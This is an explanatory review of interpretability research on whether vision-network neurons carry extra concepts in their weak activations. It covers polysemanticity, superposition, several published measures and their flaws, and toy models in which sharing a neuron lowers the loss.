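# Do Neurons in Vision Networks Carry Extra Concepts in Their Weak Activations?

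## The question, the basic terms and the rival answers

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes the pixels of a picture and computes a score for each category in a list, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". It learns to do this from labelled photographs instead of following rules written by hand. Engineers set the network's weights to random numbers, then run the photographs through it in batches. After each batch they compute a loss, a number that grows with the network's mistakes, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough steps the network classifies pictures well, but people can't easily tell from the weights how it does so, which is what interpretability research tries to find out.

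Much of that research looks at neurons one at a time. A neuron is one unit of a network layer. It multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias) to get a sum z, and passes z through a function to produce its output, called its activation. The function is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most image networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same weights at every position of the picture. In these networks, a neuron is a whole channel, which produces a map of activations over the image, with high values wherever the thing it responds to appears.

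Researchers usually learn what a neuron responds to by collecting the pictures that activate it most. The weaker activations are far more numerous and harder to interpret. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for describing neurons automatically, includes a check on some of the most interpretable neurons in two networks. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of pictures quite well, but many pictures in the top 1% and 5% showed different concepts, only slightly related to the description. This is partly because a concept that appears in one picture in a thousand can fill at most a fiftieth of the top 5%, but that doesn't explain why the other pictures activate the neuron. Training might put usable concepts in the weaker activations, leave them there by accident, or leave mostly noise.

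### A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it strongly show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes how to test whether the neuron responds to some property that cats and cars share. If that property were "sleekness", other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should activate the neuron too. In experiments of this kind on this sort of neuron, only cats and cars did. The test can't rule out a shared property that people have no word for, but two unrelated responses in one neuron is the simpler explanation.

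"Cat face" is a concept, meaning a property that people can name. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it. Features often match concepts, but they don't have to. Olah and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a coarse pattern on one side and a fine pattern on the other. These neurons puzzled them at first, but they now think the neurons help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. People would not have listed this property as a concept beforehand. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions and do not commit to any of them.

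### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Both terms depend on what counts as a response, and AISafety.info defines them by what makes a neuron activate strongly. Under that definition, a neuron that activates strongly only for cats is monosemantic even if it activates weakly for many cars, so it can be labeled monosemantic without anyone examining its weak activations.

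Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron. Superposition is a claim about how a whole layer represents its features. A layer of m neurons puts out m numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of m dimensions. Suppose that each feature has its own direction in that space. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the layer's output is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + ξ,

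where ξ is whatever the features leave unexplained. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so a layer that represents more than m features has to let some of their directions overlap. That is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, adopt a definition with a further condition: some decoder must be able to read the feature values back to a stated accuracy. Overlap alone could just be a muddle.

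The price of overlap is interference. A linear readout of feature i along a direction vᵢ gives

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ,

which is the signal, then the cross-talk from every other feature whose direction overlaps with the readout, then the residual. Elhage and colleagues put the effect in words: "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating." Their toy models show that a network can still gain by the arrangement when each feature is rarely present.

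Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition in at least three ways, so they don't prove it. The simplest way is rotation. Shi and colleagues take two features, each stored on its own neuron, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back fully recovers the features. Useful computation can also make neurons look polysemantic. A network can multiply x by y by computing the squares of x + y and x − y, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A neuron that handles x + y fires when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic if we treat x and y as the features, although there are only two quantities and two dimensions.

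A network might also represent features as something other than directions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up one layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, and the network's classification changed to cheetah. So the size of an activation can affect which category the network predicts as well as how strongly it predicts it. This result is hard to reconcile with a purely directional account, and it is especially relevant to weak activations.

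The most extreme possibility is a code with no features in any ordinary sense. Each neuron would act as one digit of a long binary number that identifies the picture, so it would fire for an arbitrary-looking list of pictures. Theorists have constructed such networks, but they need weights so extreme that training is unlikely to produce them.

Superposition comes closer to implying polysemanticity than the reverse. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must take part in more than one feature, because there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own. But researchers might not call that neuron polysemantic if its features are related, as two breeds of dog are. Other neurons in the layer may take part in only one feature, so superposition in the layer doesn't show whether a particular neuron is polysemantic. And if a second feature contributes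 only weakly to a neuron, a researcher who looks only at the strongest activations will miss it.

The distinction matters here because under superposition, sharing neurons should lower the loss, since the network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. That reason is absent in a mere rotation and in incidental polysemanticity, where chance at the start of training puts two features on one neuron even though there are enough neurons to separate them.

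### Three meanings of "sub-threshold"

People who discuss weak activations often call them "sub-threshold", and the word covers three different things.

"Weak" can mean below zero before the ReLU. In an example from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both fire, a car neuron in a later layer gets input from both and activates. Neurons for the other meanings get too little input to rise above zero, so the ReLU sets their outputs to zero. The layers that read those outputs receive the same zero however far below zero the sum was before the ReLU.

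"Weak" can also mean below a cutoff that an analyst has chosen. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) points out that the main labelling methods look only at the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. Network Dissection (2017) sets each neuron's threshold τ so that an activation reaches it with probability 0.005, then looks for the labelled concept that best overlaps the regions above τ. The network does not apply this threshold. The InceptionV1 neuron 3b:379, which responds to curves of a certain orientation, fires in 11% of cases according to *Curve Detectors*, a study of such neurons, so a cutoff at the top 0.5% would discard about 95% of its positive activations.

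The last meaning is "too weak to change the output". This threshold varies with the weights that later layers give to the neuron, the activity of other neurons, and how close the network was to a different answer. A small activation can therefore change the output when the decision is close, while a fairly large one may have no effect in other cases. A concept can also be perfectly readable from a layer without affecting the output. Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that a decoder can read a feature from a layer from the claim that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour.

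The question concerns the low-activation range, which covers activations above zero but well below the neuron's strongest ones. This is roughly the range below the analyst's cutoff, though studies set its upper limit at different points. Experiments are needed to determine whether these activations are also too weak to affect the output, so calling this the "noise range" from the start would assume the answer.

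### The rival answers

One possible answer is that weak activations hold concepts because this lowers the loss. For example, a network could spread one feature evenly over 100 neurons, with a weight of 0.1 on each, so that the feature's direction has length 1. When the feature is fully present, it adds only 0.1 to each neuron, which may look negligible beside the neuron's main response. But a later neuron that gives each of the 100 a weight of 0.1 recovers the full value, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If networks do this and it lowers the loss, then networks trained under a constraint that keeps such concepts out of the weak range should end up with a higher loss than unconstrained networks of the same size.

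The concepts might instead be there by accident. A neuron's random starting weights may correlate slightly with two features, and training may then strengthen both correlations. One could then read the second concept from the weak activations, and later layers might even rely on it. But the network could have done as well without the overlap, so if this explanation is right, the constrained networks should reach the same loss.

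A much simpler possibility is that a neuron's weak activations represent the same concept as its strong ones, to a lesser degree. Black and colleagues describe the common view that the size of an activation loosely encodes intensity or uncertainty. The curve neuron 3b:379 fits that view well. Its strongest activations come from clean curves, and its weakly positive ones come from imperfect curves that are too flat or at the wrong angle. Values near zero before the ReLU tend to come from straight lines. Olah and colleagues also rotated pictures that activate such neurons and saw the response fade gradually as the detector for the next orientation became active. If this answer is right, pictures sorted by activation should shade from good to poor examples of the same thing, with no separate group of unrelated pictures lower down. A car is not a poor example of a cat, so a cluster of cars among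 the weak activations of a cat neuron would count against this answer for that neuron.

Finally, the weak range may hold only interference or noise, meaning cross-talk from features that the network reads elsewhere, plus the residual. If so, setting the weak activations to zero while leaving the strong ones alone should leave the loss unchanged or even lower it. The graded answer predicts that this would raise the loss, at least on pictures where the evidence for the concept is faint and the network depends on it.

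These answers can all be true of different neurons, and the line between interference and a stored concept is less sharp than the terms suggest. In the example with 100 neurons, the 0.1 that the spread-out feature adds to a cat neuron is interference for a later layer that detects cats, but a hundredth of the signal for a later layer that detects the spread-out feature. Such contributions amount to a stored concept, rather than interference, if a later part of the network combines them. Removing the weak activations of a single neuron is therefore a poor test, since it would reduce the spread-out feature's value by only 1%.

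### What "deliberate" can mean

Olah and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Their evidence is a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, and has no clean car detector of its own. So the network mixes cars and dogs after it has already separated them. Olah and colleagues think this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

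Gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so calling an arrangement "deliberate" can only mean that the gradient pushes the weights towards it, and that removing it would raise the loss. Deleting part of a finished network doesn't test this well, because the loss may well rise simply because the later layers had adapted to that part, and this would happen with an accidental arrangement too. A better test is to compare the network with one that has had the chance to train without the arrangement. The car circuit is suggestive, but it lacks that comparison, and it doesn't show that cars activate the dog neurons only weakly.

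The closest published work to the claim about weak activations is on language models. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave such models an activation function in which large values in a layer suppress small ones, so 4, 1, 4, 1 becomes roughly 2, 0, 2, 0. More neurons became easy to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales the layer's activations restored the performance. The researchers suspect that this step let superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations". One of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", and found that after the rescaling its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The sorting was informal and not blinded. The researchers had originally added the rescaling step because they thought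 it might make training easier, which could account for some of the recovery. They call the evidence circumstantial, and that seems right.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), also about language models, makes the related claim that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of one neuron's activations, often with limited overlap. The overlap was greatest in the neurons that mattered least for the concepts, and some polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 showed no separation. Restricting an intervention to one concept's range reduced the damage to other concepts. If the pattern held in image networks, the strength of an activation could help to tell a cat from a car. That would not show that training favours putting concepts in the weak range, because ranges could also separate by chance.

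For image networks, the strong claim is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. It holds that training places concepts in the low-activation range because the network performs better with them there. An image network that does not rescale its activations for each image would need another way to use such small values, either large weights in the next layer or the sum of many weak activations.

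## How polysemanticity and superposition are measured

Most published measures of polysemanticity and superposition were not designed to account for weak activations, and some exclude them. Measures for single neurons depend on how similar the images that activate a neuron are to one another. Measures for whole layers depend on feature directions, which researchers know in toy models but have to estimate in trained image networks.

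### Clustering a neuron's strongest patches

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes an index that is high when a neuron's strongest activations fall into separate groups that people can name. For each neuron, Gupta and Kumar collect the 50 image patches with the highest activations and pass them through CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. CLIP turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding, and patches with similar content get similar embeddings.

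The index combines three scores:

- **S, for separation.** A clustering procedure divides the patches into two to five groups. If a is a patch's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). S is the average silhouette for the best number of groups, or zero if that average is negative.
- **Q, for agreement with category labels.** Q = 2I/(H₁ + H₂), where I is the information that the groups and the labels share, and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies. It runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.
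- **D, for distinct names.** CLIP compares each group's average embedding with 1,602 text prompts. D is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the groups.

Any of these scores can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar also compute each one 20 times on scrambled data. They subtract the mean of the scrambled-data scores from the real score, divide by their standard deviation to get z, and convert z to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score at chance level becomes 0.5, and one far above chance approaches 1. The index is the product of the three converted scores, so a neuron at chance on all three gets 0.125.

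The scrambling for Q shuffles the group assignments, which makes sense. For S, Gupta and Kumar describe rotating all of a neuron's embeddings together, but a rotation doesn't change the distances between patches, and the silhouette depends only on those distances. The scrambled scores should therefore be almost identical to the real ones. Yet S alone perfectly separated real neurons from scrambled data in the last stage of the network, so either the procedure differed from the description or something other than clustering produced the separation.

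Gupta and Kumar applied the index to the last two stages of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. These stages are called layer3 and layer4. One layer4 neuron's patches split about 54 to 46 between column-like vertical structures and foliage. Another layer4 neuron responded to dog faces throughout and scored lower. Overall, layer4 scored much higher than layer3, with its median neuron above layer3's 75th percentile. They conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. That may be true, but some of the rise could come from the index itself. Q is high only when groups match categories, and the top layer3 neurons respond to textures such as fur and stripes, which occur in many categories. A neuron that responds to two unrelated textures could therefore get a low score.

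The ranking of neurons is also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42. Replacing CLIP's text encoder gave values of D that correlated with the original values at about 0.21.

To check that the groups matter to the neuron, Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring layer4 neurons and replaced the picture patch that most activated each one. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. Patches from the neuron's other group or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Putting the matching patch elsewhere in the picture barely changed the activation at the original position. So the patch's content affects the neuron, but the drop with the other group's patch is odd, because if the neuron responds to both groups, either kind of patch should activate it strongly. Perhaps the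 patch clashed with its new surroundings, since neurons this deep in the network respond to much of the picture.

This index excludes weak activations. A layer4 neuron has 49 positions per picture at the usual input size, so even 10,000 pictures would give 490,000 activations, and 50 patches would be the top 0.01%. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the index "may miss polysemanticity that manifests at moderate activation levels."

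### Weighting every picture by its activation

The MonoSemanticity score is high when a neuron responds to one kind of picture. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare ordinary neurons with the units of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, with one unit for each direction.

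They rescale each neuron's activations over a large set of pictures so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If ãₙ is the rescaled activation for picture n, and sₙₘ is the similarity of pictures n and m, the score is

MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different pictures. The similarity comes from the embeddings of a separate image network. It is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

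This measure has no cutoff, so weak activations count. A pair of pictures that both activate the neuron at 0.1 gets a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for a pair at the maximum, but weak activations can outweigh strong ones if there are enough of them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show koalas and activate a neuron at 1, that koala pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0. If the other 9,900 pictures give an activation of 0, the neuron scores 0.9. If one of those pictures gives 0 and the other 9,899 give 0.05, the neuron scores about 0.025, although its activations still separate koalas perfectly from everything else.

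In CLIP's image network, the best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer that Pach and colleagues examined, while the best sparse-autoencoder units scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even when the autoencoder had no more units than the layer had neurons, about 90% of its units scored higher than the original neurons. But the original neurons' outputs had not passed through a ReLU, which affects the comparison. A typical picture can lie far above a neuron's minimum output and get a substantial weight in its score, while autoencoder units give exactly 0 for most pictures.

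Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a unit equally active on every picture scores the average similarity of all pairs, which they measured as 0.262 for satellite pictures. The original dimensions of a satellite-image model averaged 0.265, and trained autoencoders averaged 0.463 to 0.472. Autoencoders whose directions stayed at their random starting values, with only the part that computes the activations trained, still reached 0.437. That is 83–87% of the trained autoencoders' gain over the uniform level, and the share was about 65% on a second model. Most of the improvement in those tests therefore came from making the activations sparse, and less from finding the right directions. CLIP's neurons may likewise score 0.01 only because they are active on nearly everything, so the score doesn't show that their strongest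 activations are incoherent.

Human judgments agree with the score fairly well. Pach and colleagues asked 71 people a total of 1,000 questions about which of two neurons had the more similar and focused set of pictures, and collected three answers to each question. The majority answer matched the score on 82.8% of the questions, rising from 56.6% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 100% for pairs with the largest differences. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the raters saw only the 16 pictures that activated each neuron most, so their agreement supports the score as a description of strong activations but doesn't test it on weak ones.

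The score also barely distinguishes a second concept from noise, which is the difference that matters most for the question of what the weak range contains. Suppose the koala neuron gives 0.2 for another 100 pictures and 0 for the rest. If those 100 pictures are unrelated to one another, the score is about 0.62. If they all show cars and resemble one another as closely as the koalas do, it is about 0.65.

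Other scores treat weak activations differently. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, count a unit as active whenever it exceeds its own average activation, and ignore by how much. For each pair of pictures that activate the unit, they divide the number of units active on both pictures by the number active on at least one, then average the result over pairs. A unit that is usually 0 has a low average, so many of its weak activations count as much as its strongest. They made this change mainly because the MonoSemanticity score depends on the network that supplies the similarities. Two random pictures have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, another image network, so scores computed with CLIP were higher.

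*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses two measures that come closer to isolating the weak range. Binary purity is the share of a unit's activating pictures that belong to its most common category. Weighted purity uses the same category but weights each picture by its activation. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on 50 pictures of dogs, and 0.1 on another 10 pictures of dogs and 40 pictures of other things. Its binary purity is 60%, but its weighted purity is 93%. The gap shows that the weak activations are more mixed than the strong ones, but not whether the 40 other pictures have anything in common.

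### Random directions can look coherent too

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may share a pattern for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and, for comparison, also drew random directions through the 768-dimensional space. A random direction's activation is the dot product of the sentence's embedding and that direction, which mixes all 768 neurons.

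Two annotators looked at the ten sentences with the highest activations for each neuron or random direction and noted any shared pattern, such as quoted speech or population statistics. They also saw sets of ten randomly drawn sentences, without knowing which sets were which. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). The patterns were about equally strong, matching an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

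The sentences furthest along any direction in BERT's embedding space tend to share a topic, mostly because BERT places similar sentences near one another. The topic depends on which sentences are in the collection. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in one collection and to historical events with dates in another. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

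So coherent top examples don't show that a neuron is a special unit of the network's representation, and several coherent groups don't show that the network stores several features in it. A random direction that happens to reach two neighbourhoods would also look polysemantic. The Polysemanticity Index can't rule this out, because its scrambled data don't include random directions. The BERT experiment used text, and image neurons that follow a ReLU may differ more from random directions than BERT's neurons do. But Benson and colleagues' results with random autoencoder directions suggest the same problem with images, and labelling methods find labels even in untrained networks.

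Claims about weak activations also need a random-direction control. If many pictures of cars weakly activate a cat neuron, the useful comparison is with pictures in the same activation range along random directions in the same layer. Comparing them only with randomly chosen pictures is too easy a test.

### A difference in averages is not a code

Researchers may also find that pictures with a concept activate a neuron more, on average, than pictures without it. If the concept is rare, this difference is weaker evidence than it seems.

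Suppose that a neuron's activation averages 0.1 on background pictures and 0.3 on pictures of snow. Activations in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and snow appears in 1% of pictures. The averages differ by two standard deviations, so a random snow picture would have a higher activation than a random background picture 92% of the time. But a picture with an activation of exactly 0.3 has only about a 7% probability of showing snow. That activation is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely for a snow picture as for a background picture, but background pictures are 99 times as common, so the odds of snow are 7.4 to 99. The activation has to reach 0.43 before snow is as likely as not, and only about a tenth of snow pictures reach that level.

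The usual tests can hide this. Benson and colleagues test whether a unit represents a land-cover class on samples balanced between pixels of that class and other pixels. Balancing is reasonable for testing whether the unit separates the two, but with equal numbers of snow and background pictures, the same activation of 0.3 would make snow 88% likely. Their threshold is also much lower than the separation in this example. They count a unit as aligned with a class if it ranks a random pair correctly at least 65% of the time, or wrongly at least 65% of the time. By this test, the median original dimension of one satellite model aligned with 12 of 20 groups of concepts. The test counts weak activations fully because it ranks all pixels. The result shows that the dimensions are correlated with many concepts, but a later layer could not necessarily read those concepts from one dimension.

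A later layer can combine several neurons, though. If three neurons behave like the one above, vary independently, and all have an activation of 0.3, the odds of snow become e⁶ to 99, a probability of about 80%. So a weak activation that is nearly useless alone can be part of a good code, depending on the other neurons and whether their errors are independent.

### Measuring a layer whose feature directions are known

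If the direction wᵢ of every feature is known, one can measure overlap without looking at any pictures. The simplest measure is feature capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap lowers it. As Shi and colleagues explain, the capacities in a layer of m neurons can't add up to more than m, so one can think of Cᵢ as the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Two features pointing in opposite directions get 1/2 each, and five spread evenly around a plane get 2/5 each. Rotating all the directions together changes nothing, so capacity measures superposition and not the polysemanticity of particular neurons.

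Capacity has no cutoff below which overlaps are ignored, but overlaps are squared, so small ones have little effect individually. An overlap of 0.1 between directions of length 1 adds only 0.01 to the denominator. Many small overlaps can still add up. Suppose each of 100 neurons has its own feature, and another 100 features are each spread over all the neurons with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, with their directions at right angles to one another. Each neuron's own feature then has 100 overlaps of size 0.1, which together add 1 to the denominator and halve the feature's capacity.

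Capacity does not show whether anyone could read the features back. Shi and colleagues therefore introduce the packing degree, which counts readable features per neuron. They measure how well a decoder reads feature i by

Rᵢ² = 1 − (average squared error in fᵢ)/(variance of fᵢ),

which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for always guessing the average. The packing degree is the size of the largest set of features that one decoder can read with Rᵢ² of at least 1 − ε, divided by m. Every feature in the set must also overlap with another one in it. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than it has neurons. A layer with no overlap gets 0, however well one can read it.

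The packing degree depends heavily on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider one neuron with output h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A decoder with a ReLU recovers f₁ from positive outputs and f₂ from negative ones, and fails only when both features are present. At p = 0.01, it reaches an R² of 0.99 for each feature, which gives a packing degree of 2 at a tolerance of, say, 0.02. No linear decoder reaches an R² above 0.5 for either feature, so the packing degree at the same tolerance is 0.

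The other measure that they introduce, the superposition benefit, comes closest to the question of whether overlap is worth having. Let R*(W) be the lowest average squared error with which a decoder of the chosen kind can reconstruct all the features from the directions W. The benefit is

S(W) = (lowest R* of any arrangement without overlap) − R*(W),

with the same number of neurons in both cases. In the one-neuron example with p = 0.01 and no limit on the decoder, an arrangement without overlap must drop one feature, which costs about 0.0099. The overlapping arrangement has an error of about 0.0002, so the benefit is about 0.0097. But a positive benefit doesn't prove that training chose the overlap for this reason. The measure concerns how well one can reconstruct the features, and a classifier's loss may depend on only some of them.

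These measures give very different results for a concept in the weak range. For example, a neuron might output 1 for a cat, 0.1 for a car, 1.1 for both and 0 for neither. The car feature has a capacity of only 0.0099, and the cat feature has nearly all the rest. An unrestricted decoder can still read both features perfectly because the four outputs differ, so the packing degree is 2. The benefit is also positive, at about 0.0099 if each feature has a probability of 0.01.

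The perfect reading relies on two generous assumptions. One is that the output contains no noise, as in Shi and colleagues' definitions. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, an output of 0.1 would raise the probability of a car only from 1% to about 1.6% among pictures without cats. The other is that the decoder can respond to 0.1 and not to 1. A single ReLU neuron reading only this output can't do that, because if it responds more to 0.1 than to 0, it responds even more to 1. The decoder would need other neurons or another layer. Measures that count features by whether some decoder can read them may therefore include weak-range concepts that the network's next layer can't use.

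### Counting effective features

In trained networks the feature directions are unknown, and Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. They add up the activations of each autoencoder unit over many inputs and divide by the total for all units, which gives each unit a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

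F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons. If 50 units have equal shares, F is 50. If the shares are unequal, F is the number of equally used units that would have the same entropy. A value of ψ above 1 indicates more effective features than neurons. For convolutional layers, Bereska and colleagues treat each position in the picture as a separate input.

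They tested the method on 100 toy models that squeeze 20 features into five neurons. The autoencoders' estimates correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the toy models' weights. But the absolute numbers depend on the autoencoder. With a weak penalty on activations, the count kept growing as they added units, because the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. With a stronger penalty, the count levelled off. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings, as they do when studying the effect of adversarial training.

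Weak activations count toward this measure in proportion to their size, but the autoencoder may remove some of them first. Its training loss adds a penalty of λ times the activation to the squared reconstruction error. For a single feature of strength a and activation z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.1, a typical setting in these experiments, a perfectly trained unit would output 0 for any feature strength below 0.05, so the penalty creates an unintended cutoff.

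Features that survive still count for less if they are weak or rare. If there are two features and one has a tenth of the other's total activation, F is about 1.36 rather than 2. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 autoencoder units were active at least sometimes, but F was only 5,600. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but F can be smaller than that number. They give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features that are mostly rare and amount to only 50 effective ones. If its layer had 100 neurons, ψ would be 0.5, indicating no superposition, but 100 dimensions can't hold 1,000 directions at right angles. Rare features add the least to F, yet the toy models suggest they are the most likely to share dimensions.

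Given the imaginary neuron for cats and cars, an autoencoder would most likely represent a car as a faint cat and count one feature, because it describes features as directions and both concepts lie in the same direction within a single neuron. If the car feature were instead spread over many neurons, it would have its own direction, and the autoencoder could find it however weakly it contributed to each neuron. Individual neurons could therefore carry extra concepts in their weak range even when ψ is low, and a high ψ doesn't show that the extra features are in that range.

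## Theory and toy models in which sharing a neuron lowers the loss

Much of the theory of superposition comes from toy models, which are very small networks trained on made-up data. Researchers choose the features, so they can directly compare the losses of different arrangements. In several of these models, letting features share dimensions lowers the loss. Results differ between models on whether the extra features sit in weak activations.

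### Squeezing many features into few dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each number xᵢ is the value of one feature. It is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i, and b contains one bias per feature. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h and wᵢ, adds the bias and applies a ReLU. The loss is the average of

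Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on the sparsity. When all the features are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores the four most important features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the same network stores only the two most important features, one per dimension, at every sparsity.

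The final ReLU removes negative interference. If only one feature is present and another points the opposite way, the second feature's reading is negative, and the ReLU sets it to 0, the correct value. This kind of interference therefore causes errors only when at least two features are present at once. With five features at 90% sparsity, about 80% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. At 80% sparsity the figure is about 61%, so features occur together more often and storing fewer of them gives a lower loss.

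Elhage and colleagues found that the network tended to place features at right angles to each other if they often appear together, and to let them interfere if they rarely do. This fits the suggestion by Olah and colleagues that InceptionV1 can mix cars with dogs with little harm because the two seldom appear in the same picture.

### Two features in one dimension

The earlier example, in which one neuron stores two features as h = x₁ − x₂, also shows exactly when sharing a neuron lowers the loss. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h), and the loss weights errors on both equally.

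| x₁, x₂ | Probability | h | Readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Only the last row has an error, so the expected squared error is 2p². If we instead give the whole dimension to the first feature and always guess the second at its mean, p, the expected squared error is the second feature's variance, p(1 − p). Sharing has the lower error when 2p² < p(1 − p), which means p < 1/3. For example, sharing gives an error of 0.02 rather than 0.09 at p = 0.1, but 0.5 rather than 0.25 at p = 0.5.

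Shi and colleagues work through the same example, but their alternative outputs 0 for the dropped feature. Its error is then p, and the threshold rises to 1/2. They point out that outputting the mean gives a lower error, so 1/3 is the fairer threshold.

The threshold also depends on the second feature's importance. If errors on that feature are weighted by I, with I no greater than 1, the loss is (1 + I)p² from sharing and I·p(1 − p) from dropping the feature. Sharing gives the lower loss when p < I/(1 + 2I). For I = 0.1 the threshold is 1/12, so storing a minor feature in a major feature's neuron lowers the loss only when the minor feature is rare.

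Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying feature importance and sparsity. The networks switched abruptly between dropping the extra feature, storing it in the opposite direction to the other feature, and giving it the whole dimension. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the model exactly without its bias and found that when both features are common and important, the best weights can also be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each. Both features then increase h by similar amounts, so they can't be distinguished from h alone.

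### What happens to weak values

Opposite pairs create only negative interference when one feature is present, but larger groups can also create positive interference. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. A feature at full strength adds 0.31 to the output for each of its two neighbours. The final ReLU passes this positive value, but a negative bias can remove it.

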